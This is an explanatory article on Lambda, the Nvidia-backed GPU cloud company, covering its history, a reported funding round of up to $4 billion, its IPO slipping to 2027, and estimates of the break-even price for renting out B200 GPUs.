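# Lambda's funding round of up to $4 billion and its planned 2027 IPO

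## What is Lambda, and what does it sell?

Lambda is an American company that rents out Nvidia's AI chips. According to Now Finance's *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*, The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that Lambda was raising up to $4 billion at a valuation of about $14.5 billion. This would be its last private round before an initial public offering (IPO), when it would first sell shares on a stock exchange. Lambda's managers hope to hold the IPO in 2027.

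### GPUs and the companies that rent them out

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip originally designed to draw images in video games. Drawing an image means doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once, so a GPU has thousands of small units that calculate in parallel. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, need enormous amounts of the same kind of arithmetic. Stephen Balaban, one of Lambda's two founders, recalls in an interview with Investment Reports, *Stephen Balaban* (2026), that he read the AlexNet paper early in his career. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote it, were among the first to train an image-recognition network on Nvidia GPUs.

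Developers use GPUs to train AI models and to run them. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data, and a large model requires thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Owning enough GPUs for training is especially expensive. Lekhi (2025), in *Lambda*, a profile for the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary, cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs over 90 to 100 days. Lekhi puts the price of Nvidia's later H100 and H200 chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each.

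Suppose a developer needs 2,000 H100s for two months. At Lekhi's prices, the chips alone would cost $50 million to $80 million, before servers, network, building and electricity. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed a rate of $5.54 per GPU per hour for a cluster of 256 H100s in October 2026. At that rate, renting the chips would cost about $16 million with all of that included. The comparison changes for someone who needs the chips for years, and Lambda's history began with a case where buying was a much better deal.

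Lambda is a neocloud. Eastmoney's *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026) defines a neocloud as a company that buys GPUs and other specialised chips and rents them to customers who build or run AI tools. CoreWeave, a larger rival that listed its shares in March 2025, is also a neocloud. Much of the world's rented computing comes from the hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies. Lekhi puts Amazon's share of the cloud market in 2025 at 30 percent, Microsoft's at 22 percent and Google's at about 12 percent. Hyperscalers rent out GPUs as one of many services, which also include databases and web hosting.

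In December 2020, Stephen's brother and co-founder, Michael Balaban, gave The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computer systems, the technical case for a separate AI cloud. He said Amazon designed its cloud for online commerce, where an hour's outage can cost customers a great deal, so it pays for spare equipment of every kind. A three-day training run can survive losing an hour, and the machines' distance from the user matters little. An operator that serves only AI can therefore save on redundancy and pack its machines more tightly. Balaban contrasted the 11 to 14 kilowatts of power and cooling per rack in a typical cloud data center with up to 50 kilowatts for racks that have their own chillers. This was a sales argument from a competitor of Amazon, and it fits training better than inference, where an outage cuts off people who are using the product.

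Some customers split training and inference between providers. In Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, an interviewee from the drug developer said it trained on GPUs reserved from Lambda, typically for $500,000 to $1 million a month, because training needs identical machines on a very fast network. The company ran most of its inference, which had spikes in demand, on Amazon.

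It is less clear that Lambda is cheaper. Lekhi presented low prices as an advantage of the specialists and quoted hourly H100 rates of $3.90 to $4.92 at Amazon, $6.98 at Microsoft and roughly $11 at Google. A year later Lambda was charging $3.99 to $4.29 for the main version of the same chip, which falls within Amazon's earlier range. Prices from different years are not conclusive, but these do not show much of a discount to Amazon. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, so the two groups are not simply rivals. Asplund (2026), in *No side quests for Lambda*, counts Microsoft among Lambda's main customers.

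### From face recognition to a GPU cloud

Twins Stephen and Michael Balaban, who both studied at the University of Michigan, founded Lambda in 2012 according to Lambda (2026), or in 2013 according to The Next Platform. The earlier date fits better with Lekhi's account of Lambda's first product. In June 2012 Facebook bought Face.com and shut down its face-recognition service, leaving more than 45,000 developers without it. Lambda released a replacement that their software could use. Within a year, Lekhi reports, over 1,000 developers were sending it more than 5 million requests a month.

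It did not work as a business. Stephen Balaban says he added a consulting firm to keep the company going before it had venture investors. Michael, who had been running servers for the social network Nextdoor, joined full time in March 2015. That year the brothers read a paper on using a neural network to redraw any picture in the style of a given painter, and used the method to build DreamScope, an app that turned users' photographs into paintings.

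DreamScope started on a single GPU server rented from Amazon. After a post on Reddit, it drew up to 30,000 new users a day, and the bill rose until the founders expected to run out of money within two or three months. Michael Balaban told The Next Platform that they were paying Amazon $40,000 a month and found they could build the same capacity themselves for $60,000, which "would pay for itself in a month and a half." Commercial space was expensive, so they installed a small data center at the home of a friend who had a large house and plenty of electric power. Their Amazon bill fell by 95 percent.

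The figures are consistent, since $60,000 divided by $40,000 a month is about six weeks. But a founder recalled them about five years later, and the calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, the founders' labor and the rent a landlord who wasn't a friend would have charged. Balaban added that times and hardware had changed and that the company now took "a slightly different view."

By the end of 2016 the brothers had noticed that other AI teams were using up their money in the same way, and they gave up the app to sell machines, at first through Amazon's online store. Lambda released a desktop workstation and a server in 2017 and formally opened its GPU cloud in 2018. Universities were the early market. In 2020, when the company had nearly 30 people, Stephen Balaban claimed 47 of the 50 richest research universities as customers. The founders still competed on price, offering a cabinet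 of 40 GPUs for around $650,000, against perhaps $1.2 million for Nvidia's own systems with the same chips.

Lambda has since stopped selling workstations and servers, ending sales on 29 August 2025, according to *On-Premises to Cloud Consultation*, its page for former hardware customers. Lambda said that power, cooling and on-site support became harder with each new generation of chips. That reason is convenient for a company that would rather sell cloud services, but the physical problem is real. Stephen Balaban says one GPU draws roughly a kilowatt, so even a few dozen need more power and cooling than an ordinary office can supply. In September 2025, Lekhi reports, Lambda also closed its chat assistant and a service that ran ready-made AI models for developers. Asplund interprets these changes as a shift from being the "developer-friendly" alternative to CoreWeave to competing with it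 for the largest buyers, the leading AI laboratories and the hyperscalers.

### What Lambda sells now

What remains is one product, access to GPUs, in very different sizes.

Lambda's smallest product is the instance, a rented machine with one to eight GPUs. Customers sign up online and pay by the hour, and machines are first come, first served. In October 2026, a B200, the newest Nvidia chip on Lambda's price list, cost $6.69 an hour in the largest machines and $6.99 in the smallest. The V100, which Lambda was still building into new racks in 2020, cost $0.79. The machines come with Lambda Stack, a set of open-source AI tools that Lambda has tuned for its own hardware, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

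Lambda also rents out what it calls 1-Click Clusters, which have from 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs and which customers reserve for two weeks or longer. The price per GPU is higher here, at $9.86 an hour for each B200 in a cluster of 16, falling to $8.87 in clusters of 256 or more. The smallest B200 cluster therefore costs about $53,000 before tax for two weeks. For the extra money, the customer gets a block of GPUs for a fixed period, on a private network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Lambda publishes no prices for terms of more than a year.

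Lambda publishes no prices above that size, and lists "Superclusters" with an invitation to call. In September 2025 it was advertising private clouds of 1,000 to more than 16,000 GPUs on contracts of one to three years. Each cloud would be in a locked cage for a single customer.

The largest arrangement gives a customer a whole site. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026), citing a single unnamed person, describes such a contract between Lambda and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for a data center in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing the project. Lambda has divided work this way before. Lekhi writes that it has placed thousands of GPUs in colocation centers, buildings where another company provides the space and power. This approach leaves Lambda dependent on builders. In July 2026,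 Stephen Balaban named finished data centers with power as the industry's main bottleneck, ahead of chips.

It is hard to say how many GPUs Lambda has running, because its cluster sizes show what it offers for sale rather than what it owns. Lambda claimed more than 150,000 cloud users in 2025, and in May 2026 it wrote of "tens of thousands of customers." Both may be true if many people open accounts but few become paying customers, though these are the company's own counts. Lambda aims to have 3 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. At Stephen Balaban's figure of one kilowatt per GPU, that would be enough for at most 3 million GPUs, and fewer once the power for cooling and other equipment is included.

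### The change of leadership in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 Lambda announced that Michel Combes would take over as chief executive from Stephen Balaban, who became chief technology officer. Michael Balaban moved to a new post, chief product officer. John Donovan, a former head of AT&T's communications business, became chairman of the board.

Combes comes from telecommunications. He had been chief executive of the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, the American mobile operator Sprint and SoftBank International, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. At the time of the announcement he was chairman and chief executive of Brightspeed, an American broadband company, and Lambda did not say whether he would give up those posts. Several of the other new managers have a similar background. The finance chief, Charles Fisher, had worked at the cable company Charter Communications before joining the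 car-sharing company Turo, and the chief legal officer, David Connolly, came from the telecoms group Altice. These managers are used to borrowing and spending billions on networks that take years to pay back, and Lambda listed "capital formation", or raising money, first among Combes's tasks.

No published source shows that Lambda made the appointments to prepare for its IPO. Eastmoney writes that they seem intended to ready the company for public investors, but offers no evidence beyond the timing. Lambda did not mention a listing in its announcement, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Cloud Provider Lambda Taps Former Sprint CEO as New Leader* (2026) describes the aim only as positioning the company for growth. A company planning 3 gigawatts of data centers would want an experienced fundraiser in charge whether or not it meant to list. Lambda was also already working toward a listing under Stephen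 Balaban. Asplund reports that it had hired Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citi for one by September 2025.

The money Combes has to raise comes as equity and debt. With equity, a company sells shares in itself. The buyers become part-owners who gain or lose with its value and never have to be repaid, while the earlier owners hold a smaller part of the company. With debt, the company borrows and must pay interest and return the sum on fixed dates, however business is going. If it fails, the lenders have a claim ahead of the shareholders. Lambda uses both. In August 2026, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported on the talks that preceded the October round, only months after the company had borrowed $917 million for chips.

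## What are the terms of the round, and how did the IPO slip to 2027?

The Wall Street Journal reported the round on 6 October 2026. According to Eastmoney's account of that report, the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue Management are leading the round, and the $14.5 billion valuation does not include the new money of up to $4 billion. The 2027 IPO date depends on preparations and market conditions.

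The Journal's information came partly from a letter that Now Finance says was addressed to the company's limited partners. Now Finance cites the letter for the 2027 target and, apparently, for the growth of Lambda's signed orders from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. Limited partners are the outside investors in a private fund, but Lambda is a corporation with shareholders, so the letter probably came from a fund that owns Lambda shares or hopes to buy some. If so, the 2027 date is a fund manager's account of Lambda's plans, written for clients who would like to hear that a listing is near.

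By 5 December 2026 Lambda had not announced the round, and no news report had described it as closed. Lambda also had not published a prospectus, the document with audited accounts that a company must issue before an IPO. This is only weak evidence about timing, because US rules let a company submit a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission and publish it as late as 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Lambda may already have begun this process.

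### What a valuation of $14.5 billion means

The $14.5 billion is a pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives. If Lambda raises the full $4 billion, the post-money valuation, which includes the new money, is $18.5 billion, and the new investors own 4/18.5 of the company, or about 21.6 percent. An earlier investor who held 10 percent would then hold about 7.8 percent. If Lambda raises only $2 billion at the same price, the new investors get 12.1 percent of a company worth $16.5 billion.

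Eastmoney says the $14.5 billion valuation is pre-money, and the calculations here follow that. Now Finance doesn't say whether the figure includes the new money. If the figure did include it, Lambda would be worth $10.5 billion before a full $4 billion round, and the new investors would own 27.6 percent of the company.

Lambda last sold shares in November 2025, at a post-money valuation of $5.9 billion, according to *Lambda Upcoming IPO*, a guide from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. The new pre-money valuation, which excludes the cash being raised, is about 2.5 times that. The new post-money valuation of $18.5 billion would be 3.1 times the November figure, but it would include $4 billion of the new investors' cash, so it overstates the gain on existing shares.

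The share price gives the same result. Forge lists the November 2025 price as $32.27, which implies about 183 million shares at a $5.9 billion valuation. At $14.5 billion, the same number of shares would be worth about $79 each. Lambda has probably issued some shares since then, for example to employees, which would put the new price below $79 and the earlier investors' gain somewhat below 2.5 times.

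The $5.9 billion is an outside estimate, which Eastmoney attributes to Lambda's announcements and Forge's calculations. Premier Alts, another site that tracks private companies, has $5.4 billion, which would make the rise 2.7 times. Forge also records $963.56 million raised in what it calls the Series E-1, while Lambda announced more than $1.5 billion. The difference is unexplained, but the label suggests that the rest came through another class of shares, perhaps at a different price.

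Some of the rise had already happened by the summer. Forge estimates prices between rounds, partly from trades in existing shares, and on 13 June 2026 it estimated Lambda's value at $49.25 a share, or $9 billion. Forge warns that these estimates may rely on very few trades. If this one is roughly right, Lambda's value had risen by about half in seven months, and the October price is about 60 percent above the June estimate.

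### What is still unknown

No published report gives the final size of the round, the names of investors other than the two leaders, or the kind of security Lambda is selling. The security could be ordinary shares, preferred shares or notes that later convert into shares, and which one it is affects how seriously to take the $14.5 billion figure.

Private companies usually sell late investors preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. A common one is the liquidation preference, which lets holders choose to take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold. Suppose the new investors pay $4 billion for 21.6 percent of Lambda, and a buyer later pays $6 billion for all of its shares. With ordinary shares, the new investors would receive about $1.3 billion. With a preference that ranks ahead of all others, they would recover the full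 $4 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other shareholders.

In an IPO, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and lose their preference. Investors in a last private round therefore sometimes ask for a ratchet, a promise of extra shares if the IPO price is below what they paid. At $79 a share, $4 billion buys about 50 million shares. If Lambda listed at $60, a full ratchet would raise that to about 67 million, diluting the founders, employees and earlier investors. An investor with this protection can more easily agree to a high price, because others bear much of the loss if it proves too high. There is no report that Blackstone or Coatue has asked for a ratchet, but the investors who negotiated with Lambda in January 2026 did ask for compensation if the IPO was late, so some protection in this round would not be surprising.

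It is also unclear whether all the money would go to Lambda. Late rounds often let employees and early backers sell some of their shares, and the company receives none of that money. If $1 billion of the $4 billion went to such sellers, the post-money valuation would be $17.5 billion.

Lambda has not said how it would spend the money, but the obvious guess is more data centers. Lambda (2025) said the previous round would fund "gigawatt-scale AI factories," its term for very large data centers. In a 2026 loan announcement, the company said it expected to keep borrowing against its chips to pay for new capacity, "alongside its equity base."

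### Blackstone and Coatue

Eastmoney reports only that Blackstone and Coatue have invested actively in AI and data centers in recent years. Blackstone, one of the world's largest investment firms, bought the American data center operator QTS in 2021 and led the purchase of AirTrunk, which runs data centers in Australia and Asia, in 2024. Coatue invests in both private and public technology companies. In May 2024, Coatue led a $1.1 billion equity investment in CoreWeave, Lambda's larger rival, and Blackstone co-led a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave.

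Blackstone and Coatue are also connected to Lambda's largest known customer, Anthropic, which listed both among the investors in its $13 billion round of September 2025. They may understand better than most whether Anthropic can pay its bills, which is a point in favor of their judgment. But Anthropic's shareholders also benefit when it gets the computing capacity it needs, so the two firms may have reasons to finance Lambda beyond the return on its shares. Neither firm has said that this influenced its decision.

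### The earlier rounds

Sacra estimates that Lambda raised about $2.36 billion in equity between 2012 and this round. The full $4 billion would be 1.7 times that amount.

The table uses Forge's amounts and valuations for the earlier rounds. The last column is calculated by dividing the valuation before each round's new money by the valuation after the previous round. This treats Forge's valuations as post-money and ignores any smaller share sales between rounds, so it is only a rough guide to how much existing shares gained.

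| Round | Money raised | Valuation after the round | Lead investors | Rise since previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2017 | $0.7 million | $4.5 million | not given | – |
| Seed, 2019 | nearly $4 million | $23 million | not given | 4.2 times |
| Series A, July 2021 | $15 million | $88 million | a group including Gradient Ventures | 3.1 times |
| Series B, March 2023 | $44 million | $205 million | Mercato Partners | 1.8 times |
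| Series C, February 2024 | $320 million | $1.5 billion | US Innovative Technology Fund | 5.8 times |
| Series D, February 2025 | $480 million | $2.5 billion | Andra Capital and SGW | 1.3 times |
| Series E, November 2025 | over $1.5 billion | $5.9 billion | TWG Global | 1.8 times |
| Reported in October 2026 | up to $4 billion | up to $18.5 billion | Blackstone and Coatue | 2.5 times |

Lambda's value rose most steeply with the Series C. Komo's *How much has Lambda raised?*, a company profile written for salespeople, links Lambda's rising value to the demand for GPUs that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The October price would be the largest increase since then, and the sums are now far bigger.

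The kind of investor has changed too. Komo names Gradient Ventures, Google's AI fund, among the early backers and lists OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as an individual investor in the Series B. The more varied group Lambda announced for the Series D included Nvidia, the fund manager ARK Invest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the CIA. The server makers Pegatron, Supermicro, Wistron and Wiwynn also bought shares. Companies that sell hardware to neoclouds gain from Lambda's growth even if its shares do badly, so the price they paid is weaker evidence of the shares' value.

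TWG Global, which led the Series E in November, is a holding company run by the billionaires Thomas Tull and Mark Walter. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Lambda raises $1.5B+ to build data centers* (2025) notes that Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund, which led the Series C, also took part. So one of the round's main backers was already a large investor in Lambda and had an interest in seeing its value rise. Blackstone and Coatue do not appear in the published lists of Lambda's earlier investors. If they are new, their price is a better test of Lambda's value than the November price.

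### From a 2025 listing to a 2027 one

In August 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Lambda Eyes Funding at Over $4 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Lambda could go public by the end of that year, the earliest target for its IPO, and had held early talks with banks. Lambda was also discussing a private round at a valuation of $4 billion to $5 billion, which one source expected to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Bloomberg's sources, wrote that this round could be the last before the IPO.

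By September Lambda had hired its three banks. In *Cloud provider Lambda may be gearing up for an IPO*, Szkutak (2025) cited a report by the technology news site The Information that the listing could come in the first half of 2026. Lambda did not respond to Szkutak's request for comment.

The private round closed in November as the Series E and raised much more than the August source had expected. Sacra concludes that it also closed at a higher valuation than the $4 billion to $5 billion under discussion, but that may be a misreading. Subtracting the $1.5 billion raised from the $5.9 billion post-money valuation leaves a pre-money valuation of $4.4 billion, which is within the range, and Bloomberg did not specify whether its range was pre-money or post-money.

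Less than two months later, on 8 January 2026, The Information reported that Lambda was trying to raise at least $350 million more. Mubadala Capital, which manages money for the government of the United Arab Emirates and other investors, was in talks to lead the round. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud provider Lambda reportedly raising $350M round* (2026) noted that the IPO, which Lambda had hoped to complete by July, had moved to the second half of the year, and that this round, too, might be the last before it.

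#### The Mubadala notes

The proposed deal used convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash. The noteholders would receive their shares at the IPO for about 20 percent less than the public paid. If the IPO price were $100, they would convert at $80, and $350 million in notes would become 4.375 million shares worth $437.5 million at the IPO price, a gain of 25 percent.

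The noteholders would make the same gain at any IPO price. At $50 a share, they would convert at $40 and get 8.75 million shares, again worth $437.5 million. They would lose money only if the shares fell by more than 20 percent after the listing and before they could sell. A lower IPO price would instead hurt the existing shareholders, by giving the noteholders a larger part of the company. A discount from an unknown price sets no minimum, so Komo is wrong to infer from it that Lambda and its bankers expected an IPO price comfortably above the $5.9 billion valuation.

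According to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA-supported cloud service provider Lambda raises $350 million* (2026), Lambda would owe investors in the notes millions of dollars in extra shares, or cash interest, if it failed to list within a year. The investors would also be able to buy more shares in the IPO.

It is unclear whether the deal went through. StartupIntros (2026), a database of funding rounds, dates a $350 million round led by Mubadala Capital to 3 February 2026, and Komo states that the notes closed in early 2026, but neither gives a source. Forge's guide, which has prices from mid-June, still described Lambda as raising the money, and Lambda does not appear to have announced the deal. The two databases may have recorded a report of talks as a finished deal.

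If the notes exist and the year began on 3 February, Lambda has until early February 2027 to list. An IPO later in 2027 would trigger the penalty unless the investors agreed to an extension. The October round could also affect the notes, since many convertible notes turn into shares when a company completes a large private round, but no report says whether these would. At $437.5 million, the noteholders' shares would make up about 2.4 percent of a company worth $18.5 billion, slightly diluting the other shareholders.

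#### The talks of August 2026

In June, Forge's guide still gave the second half of 2026 as the target. By late August the date had moved again, and Dina wrote that a listing was expected in 2027. Bloomberg reported at the time that Lambda was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more. 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药”* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, adds that Lambda had received several term sheets. A term sheet sets out the price and conditions an investor proposes, and most of it is usually not binding. Receiving several would mean that investors were competing, which helps explain why the price later rose.

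About six weeks passed between that report and the Journal's. In that time, Lambda's $35 billion contract with Anthropic became public, and the maximum size of the round rose from $3 billion to $4 billion. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda* (Deutscher, 2026), published on 1 September, covers the contract.

How much Lambda's valuation rose depends on whether the August figure of $12 billion included the $3 billion of new money. If $12 billion was a pre-money valuation, the increase to $14.5 billion is 21 percent. If it included the new money, Lambda was worth $9 billion before the round, the same as Forge's estimate in June, and the increase is 61 percent. The August figure was $12 billion "or more," so the true rise may be lower in either case. The Anthropic contract may not explain the whole increase, because investors who were already studying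 Lambda's books in August may well have known it was coming.

#### Why the date moved

The target date for the IPO has moved from the end of 2025 to the first half of 2026, then to the second half, and then to 2027. Lambda has given no public reason for any of these changes, and the articles reporting them don't give one either.

The stock market is a plausible explanation for the delay reported in January 2026. Wallstreetcn wrote at the time that CoreWeave had lost about half its value since October because investors were worried about its debts and data center delays. Lambda, a smaller company in the same business, would have been selling shares to the same investors. Forge also warned that Lambda might be listing in an unfriendly market.

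A closed market explains the move to 2027 less well, since it was hardly the obstacle by June 2026. CoreWeave was then worth about $64 billion, according to Komo, roughly four and a half times its value at its IPO.

The changes inside Lambda seem a more likely cause. Lambda had announced its new chief executive and management team only in May, and new managers often want time to check the accounts and forecasts before they sign a prospectus. Between June and September, Lambda's signed orders more than tripled. If it had gone public over the summer, it would have sold shares just before the largest contract in its history.

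Lambda also had less need to hurry its IPO once private investors were offering billions. If the Mubadala notes exist, missing their deadline would cost Lambda millions of dollars, according to Wallstreetcn's sources. That is small compared with the $5.5 billion gap between Forge's June estimate and the October price.

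## Can renting out GPUs make money?

Renting out a GPU is profitable if customers pay more to use it than the owner spends to buy, house, power and finance it. Lambda publishes its prices but not its costs, so outsiders can only estimate the profit. The rough calculation below estimates it for one chip, Nvidia's B200, mostly using figures published in 2026.

### What one B200 costs

A company that rents out GPUs spends most of the money up front. The GPUs also need servers and networking. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models on discarded GPUs, reports that a British retailer quoted $600,000 for a system of eight B200s, including networking, or $75,000 per GPU.

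Lambda buys in bulk and probably pays less, though perhaps not much less. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the capital cost of the GB300, a later Nvidia system, at $37.40 per watt. Sacra reports that each 72-GPU GB300 rack at Lambda's Mountain View site receives 142 kilowatts. If the per-watt figure applies to all of that power, each GPU costs about $74,000. Neoclouds also pay more than hyperscalers for Nvidia's networking equipment. In a comparison by Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud's networking cost 94 percent more, which added 10 percent to the cost of the whole cluster.

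The owner gets some of this back by selling the chip at the end. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, used H100s that sold for $40,000 in late 2023 now sell for $6,000 to $22,000, or 15 to 55 percent of that price. A six-year-old B200 would probably keep less of its value, so the calculation uses a resale value of 10 percent, or $7,500.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how AI companies bill for their models' hidden reasoning, assumes that data center space costs $150 a month per kilowatt, electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and operations, including technicians and repairs, cost 3.5 percent of the purchase price each year. Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU B200 server at up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 per GPU. With a 10 percent allowance added to that rating, and an average draw of 70 percent of the result, running one B200 costs $7,975 a year, made up of $3,540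 for space, $1,810 for electricity and $2,625 for operations.

The last cost is interest. *Who Pays for Thinking?* assumes a rate of 9.33 percent. If the owner borrows the full purchase price at that rate and the balance falls steadily from $75,000 to the $7,500 resale value, interest averages $3,850 a year. Lambda can borrow more cheaply, at least against a strong customer's contract. It priced a 2026 loan at 3 percentage points above SOFR, a US benchmark rate for overnight lending. If SOFR were 4 percent, Lambda would pay 7 percent, which would take about 12 cents off the hourly cost calculated below.

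### The break-even price

The break-even price is what the owner must charge per hour to recover all of these costs:

**Break-even price per hour = (purchase cost − resale value) ÷ (useful hours × share of hours sold) + running cost per hour sold + interest per hour sold**

Researchers use similar formulas to compare renting with owning. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) subtracts the resale value and gets $1.89 an hour for an H100, while *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides by the share of hours the GPU is in use.

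If a B200 is rented out 90 percent of the time for six years, that comes to 47,304 hours. Spread over those hours, the $67,500 that the owner will not recover by selling the chip is $1.43 an hour. The table shows how the result changes with a shorter life or fewer customers.

| Useful life | Share of hours sold | Purchase, less resale | Running costs | Interest | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
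| 6 years | 90% | $1.43 | $1.01 | $0.49 | $2.93 |
| 4 years | 90% | $2.14 | $1.01 | $0.49 | $3.64 |
| 6 years | 60% | $2.14 | $1.52 | $0.73 | $4.39 |
| 4 years | 60% | $3.21 | $1.52 | $0.73 | $5.46 |

Shortening the chip's life to four years raises the break-even price by 24 percent, and selling only 60 percent of the hours raises it by 50 percent. Either change alone leaves 31,536 hours to sell, but idle hours raise the price more because the owner still pays rent and interest during them. Together, the two changes nearly double the break-even price.

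The result is most sensitive to the purchase price. Each $10,000 off the $75,000 lowers the $2.93 figure by about 30 cents.

The calculation also leaves out some costs, including sales staff, software engineers, head office and tax. It assumes that the chip starts earning as soon as the owner pays for it, which often isn't true. Ian Philpot writes in *Neocloud Unit Economics* that a GPU loses value from the day it ships but earns only once it has power. On the six-year assumptions, each month of waiting costs about $1,250 per GPU in lost value and interest, or roughly $12.5 million for a site with 10,000 GPUs, about the number Lambda plans for Kansas City. Philpot's article recommends cryptocurrency miners' sites because they already have power, and his employer, Luxor, sells hardware to those miners, but the cost of delay is the same for any owner.

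### What GPUs rent for in 2026

Lambda's lowest hourly price for a B200, $6.69, is above every figure in the table. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied market price of $9.52 an hour on 28 November. If Lambda could charge $6.69 an hour for six years, it could cover the costs above by selling 39 percent of the hours.

The B200's price of $6.69 an hour probably won't last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) follows the A100, which Amazon began renting out at $4.10 an hour in 2020 and which now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. If the B200's price fell at the same rate, it would average $4.31 over six years, and Lambda would need to sell 61 percent of the hours to break even. If the GPUs lasted four years, Lambda would need to sell 64 percent. Both figures are close to Philpot's break-even estimate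 of about 70 percent for an operator without long contracts.

The H100's price has been much less steady. Zeoli reports that the chip rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. The spot price, for immediate use without a long commitment, had fallen to $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 that October, then rose 38 percent to $2.35 by March 2026. Nishball and colleagues link the recovery to the rapid growth of AI agents, which use far more computing than chatbots. Philpot adds that delays in installing newer chips left customers competing for the old ones. EconoTimes put the H100 at $2.95 in late November, still more than 60 percent below its 2023 peak.

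An owner's return therefore depends heavily on when they bought. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out at the spot price for 70 percent of its hours. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. The owner recovered the purchase price, before interest, in about a year and a half, but someone who bought the same chip a year later missed the most profitable year.

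Published prices also depend on what they measure. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many customers pay less than list price, so Lambda's list prices may overstate its revenue per GPU.

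List prices allow a better comparison with the hyperscalers than the 2025 rates did. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, reports September 2026 H100 prices of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at Microsoft and Amazon. Lambda's $3.99 to $4.29 is well below the hyperscalers' range but above what the cheaper specialists charge.

### Hourly rental and take-or-pay contracts

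A provider can protect itself against falling prices by signing customers to multi-year contracts. These are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved GPUs whether or not it uses them. The provider has then sold close to 100 percent of those GPUs' hours, often before installing the chips.

Customers who sign multi-year contracts expect a lower price in return. The blogger Mark Kim gives B200 contract prices of $2.88 to $3.25 an hour, roughly half the on-demand price of about $6.00. At the middle of the contract range, about $3.07, a fully sold B200 brings in $26,850 a year. At $6.00 an hour, the provider could earn the same by selling 51 percent of the hours on demand. But if the on-demand price fell by 18 percent a year, the provider would have to sell 93 percent of the hours by the fourth year to match the contract revenue.

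A B200 rented out around the clock for six years breaks even at $2.63 an hour, so Kim's contract prices leave a profit of 25 to 62 cents an hour. With a four-year life, the break-even price is $3.28, above all of those contract prices, so the provider would lose money even with every hour sold.

The contract moves the risk of falling prices to the customer only until it ends. If it ran for four years at $3.07, the provider would collect about $75,500 after running costs, enough to cover the $75,000 purchase price but almost none of the interest. Any profit would have to come from renting out or selling a four-year-old chip. Customers do still sign contracts for old chips in the present shortage. Zeoli notes that CoreWeave signed one in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

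A fixed price also prevents the provider from benefiting when the market rises. A one-year H100 contract signed in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour was 65 cents below the market by March. Over a full year, that difference comes to about $5,700 per GPU.

The provider also becomes dependent on its customer. If rental prices collapsed, a customer paying twice the market rate would have good reason to ask for new terms, and one that had run out of money could not pay at all. Sacra lists delays, renegotiations and non-renewals among Lambda's main risks. Hourly rental spreads this risk over many customers, but each of them can leave at any time.

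Lambda does both kinds of business, but the long contracts are growing. In August 2026, 金融界 described its largest product as clusters of 4,000 to more than 165,000 GPUs for a single customer, on terms of at least three years. The upper figure is about ten times what Lambda was advertising a year earlier. The reported $35 billion contract with Anthropic would shift the company much further toward long contracts. Its revenue would be steadier, but it would probably earn less per GPU than its public price list suggests.

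### Lambda's revenue and losses

Lambda has not yet published a prospectus, so the figures below come from press reports and from Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year.

| Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $425 million annualized | – | Sacra's estimate |
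| Early 2025 | $505 million annualized | – | Sacra's estimate |
| First half of 2025 | over $250 million | loss of about $24 million; gross margin about 50% | The Information for revenue; Sacra for the rest |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | over $520 million | loss of about $175 million | The Information |
| All of 2025 | about $700 million | – | Sacra's estimate |
| December 2025 | $760 million annualized | – | Sacra's estimate |
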